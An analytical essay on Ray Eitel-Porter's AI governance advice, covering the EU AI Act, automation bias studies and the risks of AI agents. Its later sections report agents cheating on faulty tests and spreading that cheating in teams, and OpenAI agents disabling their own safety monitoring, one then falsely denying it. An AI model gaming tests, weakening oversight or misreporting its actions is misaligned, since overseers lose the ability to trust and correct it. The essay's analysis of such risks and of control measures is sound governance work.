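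### Large and small companies

Eitel-Porter told Arkaro Insights that smaller firms need the same steps with simpler tools. A multinational with hundreds of use cases needs a workflow platform that logs each one and checks that people have taken the right steps at the right time. His co-author Paul Dongha similarly recommends software that gives managers a single view of all their AI systems (Dongha, in *Governing AI in the Age of Risk*). A small enterprise might manage with a spreadsheet if someone is in charge of updating it. Eitel-Porter's example is the 300-person ombudsman's office he advises.

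A small firm can keep records in a spreadsheet instead of the platform, but a spreadsheet can't hold up a project, so the firm depends more on one person's diligence. Testing is harder to scale down, because the 150 attempts at a single trick take as long in a firm of 50 people as in one of 50,000, and a small firm will often have to rely on its supplier's tests. The host acknowledges part of the problem in the summary of *Ray Eitel-Porter: Governing the Machine*, noting that mid-sized companies may adopt powerful tools faster than they build controls.

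### The EU AI Act as a global baseline

Eitel-Porter thinks a company that operates in many countries should follow the strictest set of rules everywhere, because running different processes in each country is expensive and hard to enforce. He said most multinationals already do this with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. For AI, the obvious candidate is the EU AI Act, which imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit assessment.

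His example is the oil company Shell, which he says starts from the stricter regime and lets a country or region request an exception if it finds some part of the regime bad for business. Shell reviews the request and may relax the rule locally. The advantage is that whoever wants a weaker rule has to argue for it. Eitel-Porter did not mention how many exceptions Shell has granted, which would show how much of the stricter regime applies in practice.

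However, the strictest law overall can be weaker than a local law on some points. He mentioned New York City's extra rule for AI in hiring. It requires an independent bias audit every year, which the EU Act does not, so a company that followed only the EU Act could still break the law in New York. A company with a baseline has fewer local rules to track, but it still has to track some.

By December 2025 he was less sure that the Act would become a de facto global standard, though he had been "pretty confident" of it before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. Since then, the US government had pressed the EU to weaken the Act, many European companies had complained that it was too strict, and the European Commission had proposed amendments. He called it "anybody's guess" whether the amendments would pass. But a couple of US companies had just told him they would follow the Act anyway,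 and in March 2026 he still said that many multinationals treated it as a baseline.

The Commission published the amendments on 19 November 2025, and they entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The Parliament approved them in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament's *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June (EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

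The amendments mainly delayed some duties. Those for stand-alone high-risk systems, which were due to apply in August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated that month). The amendments also simplified some duties for smaller organisations and banned AI tools that create sexual images of real people without their consent.

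Observers disagree about how much this changed. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake them for a broad pause. For example, the core transparency duties still applied to the retailer's chatbot from 2 August 2026, as planned (Stephenson Harwood, *The "Digital Omnibus" on AI*, 2026). Those duties include making sure people know they are dealing with an AI.

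The baseline has therefore survived, although its most demanding part doesn't yet bind anyone. It is harder to tell whether the baseline is global. Nagrath (2026) complains in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation* that the Act covers any provider in the world whose AI reaches users in the EU, so many US companies follow it because the law requires them to. Companies applying the Act to systems they use only outside Europe would be better evidence for Eitel-Porter's view, but a few conversations can't show how common that is.

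### Does governance enable innovation?

Eitel-Porter told Arkaro Insights that "AI governance is actually the thing that allows you to innovate", and he rejects the idea that it holds innovation back. He argues that companies hesitate to use AI because they fear it will go wrong, and that good governance gives them reason to be confident, so they use it more.

He bases the first part on experience. He wrote the book partly because he kept meeting organisations that wanted to use AI but were nervous after reading about its failures. Fear has not stopped most companies from using AI, though no doubt many were nervous. *New book urges stronger AI governance for business leaders* (Hipolito, 2025) cites an estimate by the accounting firm EY that about three-quarters of companies use generative AI but only a third have controls to manage its risks responsibly. On those figures, at least four in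 ten companies use it without such controls. Fear may still limit what they use it for. For example, a firm that lets staff draft emails with AI may hesitate to let it answer customers.

The second part depends on whether the controls catch faults. Eitel-Porter said that with governance in place, leaders know "everything possible will have been done", but a company can make a great effort and still have poor tests. Dongha goes further, promising "innovation with certainty", which red teaming cannot deliver for a system whose output varies.

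There is little research on which arrangements work. In *The Governance of Generative AI*, Jewer, Levallet and Chan aim to answer almost the same question using qualitative comparative analysis, which finds the combinations of conditions that go with a given outcome. They are studying two Fortune 500 companies, but their abstract contains only aims, not results. Joshi and colleagues' white paper, the proceedings of the 2024 summit and Loeb's roundtable collect practitioners' views. None compares AI failures or AI use between companies that have a given control and companies that don't. Such a comparison would be difficult because, as Trey Causey pointed out on The Road to Accountable AI, a responsible AI team's successes are often invisible, since they are harms that didn't happen.

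Eitel-Porter's own example counts against the third part. At a conference in New York in December 2025, he heard the chief information officer of the media company Paramount describe how the company had introduced Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. Paramount gave everyone licences, organised training, and set up policies and guardrails. Uptake and value were both well below what it expected. People became comfortable with Copilot only when the company worked out with individual business teams how the tool could help in their jobs.

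The story is second-hand and has no figures, but Eitel-Porter told it in good faith and against his own interest. He blamed the difficulty of working out how AI could help in one's own job, and some employees' worry that becoming too good with it would make them dispensable. Better testing would not have helped, because neither problem is a fear that the AI will malfunction. Paramount clearly needed more than governance, though governance may still have been necessary.

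Governance can also reduce AI use. Participants at Loeb's February roundtable consistently named speed as a main source of friction and said that people saw long reviews as barriers to innovation. This was true both of companies with a central AI team and of those that left the work to business units. At a second roundtable in April, participants reported that companies were struggling to keep training up to date with changing governance structures (Loeb's *AI Governance in Practice* (2026)). Loeb gives no numbers for either event, and people who attend a law firm's AI summit are not a representative sample. Still, the complaint about slow reviews fits ordinary experience of approval processes.

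Eitel-Porter's risk rating is a partial remedy, because a company that clears low-risk uses in a day has more time for the few that need a long review. His claim is most plausible for those few. A bank has good reason not to launch a customer chatbot it cannot test, and a sound testing process could lead it to go ahead. An employee who wants help with a spreadsheet probably gains more from an hour with someone who understands the job, and a six-week review would only delay the work.

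## Human oversight, over-trust and AI agents

Tests before launch can't catch every mistake, so Eitel-Porter also relies on people to check what AI does in daily use. His example of doing this well is the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman (LGSCO), the British complaints body whose AI committee he sits on.

### The ombudsman's workshop

The LGSCO had good reason to want help. According to its *Annual Report & Accounts 2024-25* (2025), it received 22,010 complaints and enquiries that year, 15% more than the year before, and ended the year with 2,740 cases that nobody had yet taken on. Eitel-Porter told Arkaro Insights that the head of IT and an expert on deciding complaints led a small group to explore what AI could do. They weren't data scientists and had little outside help. Their first principle was that humans make all decisions, so the AI would only sort the case documents.

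The group also developed a four-hour in-person workshop and made it compulsory for everyone. It expected staff to object to the time it would take, but they were eager to attend. Eitel-Porter said staff's "confidence and trust in AI" was around 20–30% before the training and over 90% after. He had seen few if any large companies give all their staff that much in-person training.

These figures show that the workshop made people much more comfortable with AI, but not that it made them better at judging when to rely on it. Eitel-Porter wants people to trust AI for good reason, but a survey of trust can't show whether their reasons are good. The LGSCO's *AI Strategy*, from April 2025, lists high trust after the training as a measure of success. Its other measures include the time AI saves and the number of projects that succeed, but none concerns whether staff notice AI's mistakes. When Eitel-Porter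 gave the figures in December 2025, the LGSCO was still looking into AI for sorting documents, so staff probably weren't answering from experience with it.

The workshop may have corrected an excessive suspicion of AI, which is well suited to sorting documents. To find out, the LGSCO could give investigators some files with deliberate sorting mistakes, before and after the training, and count how many mistakes they catch. Its existing quality checks don't measure this. Three times a year it reviews 21 random decision statements, and 59 of the 63 passed in 2024–25, but the reviewers don't look at the case files, so they couldn't tell if the AI had put a doctor's letter under the wrong date.

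That example also shows a limit of the rule that humans make all decisions. An investigator who trusts a badly sorted file still decides the case herself, but she bases her decision on false information.

In January 2026 the LGSCO went beyond sorting and launched a chatbot for the public, repeating that a real person would make every decision (LGSCO's *Introducing the new virtual assistant*). According to the LGSCO's official record of the chatbot, its answers may cover whether the ombudsman can investigate someone's complaint. Staff monitor the chatbot daily, and anyone who disagrees with it can still complain and have a person consider the case. But someone who is wrongly told that the ombudsman can't help may give up before a person considers their case.

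### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output more than it deserves. Eitel-Porter told Arkaro Insights that he worries about it a lot, and that the danger grows as AI improves. He argued that people stay alert when a system makes many mistakes, but find the mistakes much harder to spot when the system is wrong only 5% of the time.

As evidence, Eitel-Porter cited research in which radiologists saw AI readings of medical images, some with planted mistakes. He said that "over time" the accuracy of less experienced radiologists fell from 80% to nearly 20%, and that of experienced ones from 80% to about 45%.

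The figures match a 2023 experiment reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each to a category in BI-RADS, a standard system for describing breast images. With each image, the radiologists saw a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 images and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

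| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Eitel-Porter therefore remembered the numbers correctly but not what they measured. Accuracy was lower on images with wrong suggestions than on images with right ones, and the experiment does not show that it declined over time. The only change over time reported in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study, is that the radiologists read faster. If reviewers slowly became careless, a company could rotate them or give them breaks, but those remedies won't help much if people follow a wrong suggestion while they are still fresh.

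The experiment also doesn't support his claim that better AI makes the problem worse. It never varied the AI's accuracy. If anything it points the other way, because the supposed AI was wrong on 30% of the last 40 images, and that wasn't enough to put the radiologists on their guard. (The ten correct suggestions at the start may have won their trust.)

These figures also don't include a comparison with radiologists working alone, but a newer study by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues does. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reported in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* that ten readers interpreted 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. Where the tool missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 39% with the tool, compared with 71% without it. Eye-tracking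 cameras showed that they also looked slightly less closely at those images when using the tool.

False alarms had a different effect. On healthy cases that the AI wrongly flagged, readers were right 39% of the time with the AI and 21% without it, so they didn't simply obey the tool. The study had only ten readers, and the AI was wrong on almost half the cases, so the exact percentages won't carry over to a clinic. But the pattern suggests that a reviewer is most at risk of error when the AI flags nothing, because then nothing prompts a second look. At the ombudsman's office, an investigator would probably notice a warning about a missing letter more readily than a letter the AI had silently left out.

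Neither study tests whether over-trust grows as AI improves. This is plausible, but total harm may fall even if it does. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in a thousand documents and a reviewer catches 90% of them, so 5 get through. A better model makes only 10 errors, but the reviewer relaxes and catches a smaller share. If the reviewer catches 60%, 4 errors get through. At 45%, 5.5 get through, and the company is slightly worse off than before. The better model leaves the company worse off only if the reviewer misses more than half of its errors.

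A company can't tell which case it is in unless it measures how many errors its reviewers catch. Eitel-Porter suggested an equivalent of the fake phishing emails that companies send their staff, which here would mean planting errors for reviewers to find. He meant this to keep people alert. The weak results of phishing training are a reason to doubt that it would do so for long, but planted errors would still be a valuable way to measure how many the reviewers catch.

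Eitel-Porter agreed completely with his host's suggestion that a well-designed combination of human and machine can be more accurate than either alone. He gave the example of an AI that reminds a doctor of a rare pattern that had turned out to be cancer in ten earlier cases.

### Speed bumps

By mid-2026 Eitel-Porter was recommending "cognitive speed bumps". The host's notes to the podcast episode *Ray Eitel-Porter: Governing the Machine* describe them as deliberate pauses that make people question the machine before approving its output. According to the notes, a human in the loop helps only if that person understands the system, stays alert and has the authority to intervene.

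The phrase also appears in an experiment that Accenture ran with MIT, described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* (2024). According to Chakraborty's *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (2024), the participants were 140 Accenture research professionals. Each had 70 hours to write two summaries of company profiles and could use as much or as little of a ChatGPT text as they liked.

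The researchers randomly divided them into three groups. The first got the plain text. The second got the text with possible falsehoods marked in orange and omissions listed in blue. The third also saw purple highlighting on passages that matched the request and reliable sources. The researchers deliberately left some errors unmarked.

The plain-text group missed 31% more errors than the others in the first task and 10% more in the second. It found 17% of the omissions, compared with 54% in the two-colour group and 48% in the three-colour group. The three-colour group took 43% longer than the plain-text group on the first task and 61% longer on the second, while the two-colour group did not take significantly longer.

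This is good evidence that marking likely errors helps, but weaker evidence that pauses alone do. The colours slowed people down and also showed them where to look, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The third colour added more friction and no apparent benefit. A company that only adds an "Are you sure?" button shouldn't expect the same result. For that, it would also need a tool that can find likely errors. Such a tool was only hypothetical here, because people had helped with the highlighting. Even with two colours, participants missed nearly half the omissions.

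Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for. The three groups gave virtually the same answers, although two of them had found about three times as many omissions as the third. Renée Gosline, the MIT researcher on the project, took this as a sign of overconfidence and said that putting humans in the loop was "not enough" (Stackpole, in *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*). Whether or not it was overconfidence, participants' self-assessments didn't match how well they caught mistakes, which is another reason not to read the ombudsman's 90% as a sign of good judgement.

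### Why agents are riskier

Eitel-Porter considers AI agents riskier than chatbots because agents can act. He told Arkaro Insights that a chatbot can suggest a recipe for a dinner party, but you then buy the ingredients yourself. An agent with your credit card could order them and have them delivered to a friend's house. He thinks a chatbot has a human in the loop by default. That isn't always true, but an agent can certainly operate without one.

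His second reason is that companies often use several agents together. In his example, an employee asks for five days off in August. One agent checks how much holiday the company's policy allows, another checks how much the employee has already taken, and a third checks whether too many colleagues will be away. If all three checks pass, a fourth agent books the holiday. Each agent is typically more accurate because its task is narrow, he said, but a small chance of error at each step adds up quickly.

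If each of the four agents is right 95% of the time, all four are right about 81% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), so roughly one request in five goes wrong somewhere. Splitting the task may still be worthwhile. If a single agent could handle the whole request correctly 80% of the time, four agents would do better only if each were right more than about 94.6% of the time, because 0.946⁴ is about 0.80. At 95% the company barely gains, and at 90% the success rate drops to 66%.

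The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, meaning that one agent's mistake doesn't change the likelihood of another's. If the agents tended to fail on the same requests, all four would succeed more than 81% of the time, rising to 95% if they always failed together. Shared errors become a problem when one agent checks another. If an agent is wrong on 5% of requests and an independent checker misses a tenth of its mistakes, errors get through on only 0.5% of requests. If the checker is prone to exactly the same mistakes, errors get through on all 5%.

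Recent evidence suggests that agents can also lead each other to cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The rules forbade cheating by writing code just to pass that test, but 7% of agents working alone did so anyway. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

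Rejecting cheats didn't prevent further cheating. When an AI reviewer turned down all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but that number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after two warnings.

These were programming tasks with an impossible test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Cheating also isn't the same as an honest mistake. The agents in Eitel-Porter's example might only pass each other a yes or no, which leaves little to copy. But if they shared a log showing that an earlier agent had skipped the check on colleagues and the system had accepted the booking, others might start to skip it too. A company therefore has to test the agents as a team, rather than test each one alone and multiply the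 results. The choice of model also matters, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

### Limits on agents

Eitel-Porter told Arkaro Insights that, in the short and medium term, the only way to control agents is to have "a lot of human in the loop controls". A company might let an agent spend up to £10 by itself and require approval for anything more, or require approval for every transaction. It should also restrict the agent to good data sources and tools the company has checked.

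This is in some tension with his warning about automation bias. If reviewers over-trust an AI that is usually right, an employee who has approved two hundred sensible purchases will probably approve the next one without reading it. Requiring approval for everything may therefore produce the least attentive approvals, even though it sounds like the safest policy.

The company can ease this tension by relying mainly on hard limits and keeping human review for the few actions that are expensive or hard to undo. A payment card with a low limit works however tired or trusting the staff are. But an agent that may spend £10 at a time could make 2,000 purchases of £9 overnight and spend £18,000, so the company also needs a daily spending limit.

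It also matters whether the software enforces a limit or the agent is merely told to respect it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its own agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). One of the agents then falsely denied it, and OpenAI had no satisfying explanation.

The same problem appears in a milder form in Vaid's experiments. Agents working alone were told in one ordinary sentence that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. That was enough for 30 of the 68 to cheat, although their instructions forbade it.

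Eitel-Porter's proposed spending limit would have been irrelevant to the OpenAI cases. His rule that an agent must ask for approval would have been unreliable, because an agent that has concluded it already has permission has no reason to ask. Limiting the agent to approved tools would have helped only if none of them could change the monitoring. The surest protection is to give an agent no access to the systems that monitor it and to keep records it can't alter, since its own account of what it did may be false. This is consistent with his advice to restrict an agent's tools, but it relies much more on restricting access than on human approval.

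Smaller firms may need this protection most. According to the notes to *Ray Eitel-Porter: Governing the Machine*, Eitel-Porter doesn't dismiss the risk that an agent could badly damage a mid-sized business by deleting records, spending money or exposing data before anyone notices. The notes also describe a "company-destroying" accident as plausible, but that phrase is the host's. His co-author Miriam Vogel gave a similar warning to a US House panel in September 2026, citing simulations in which ordinary uses of agents escalated into crises (Revell (2026), in *Effective AI governance doesn't slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel*).

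Simulations can show how such an accident might happen, but not how likely it is. A firm can still take the cheapest precautions without knowing the odds. It can keep backups that the agent can't reach, let the agent read customer records but not delete them, and give it a payment card with little money on it.
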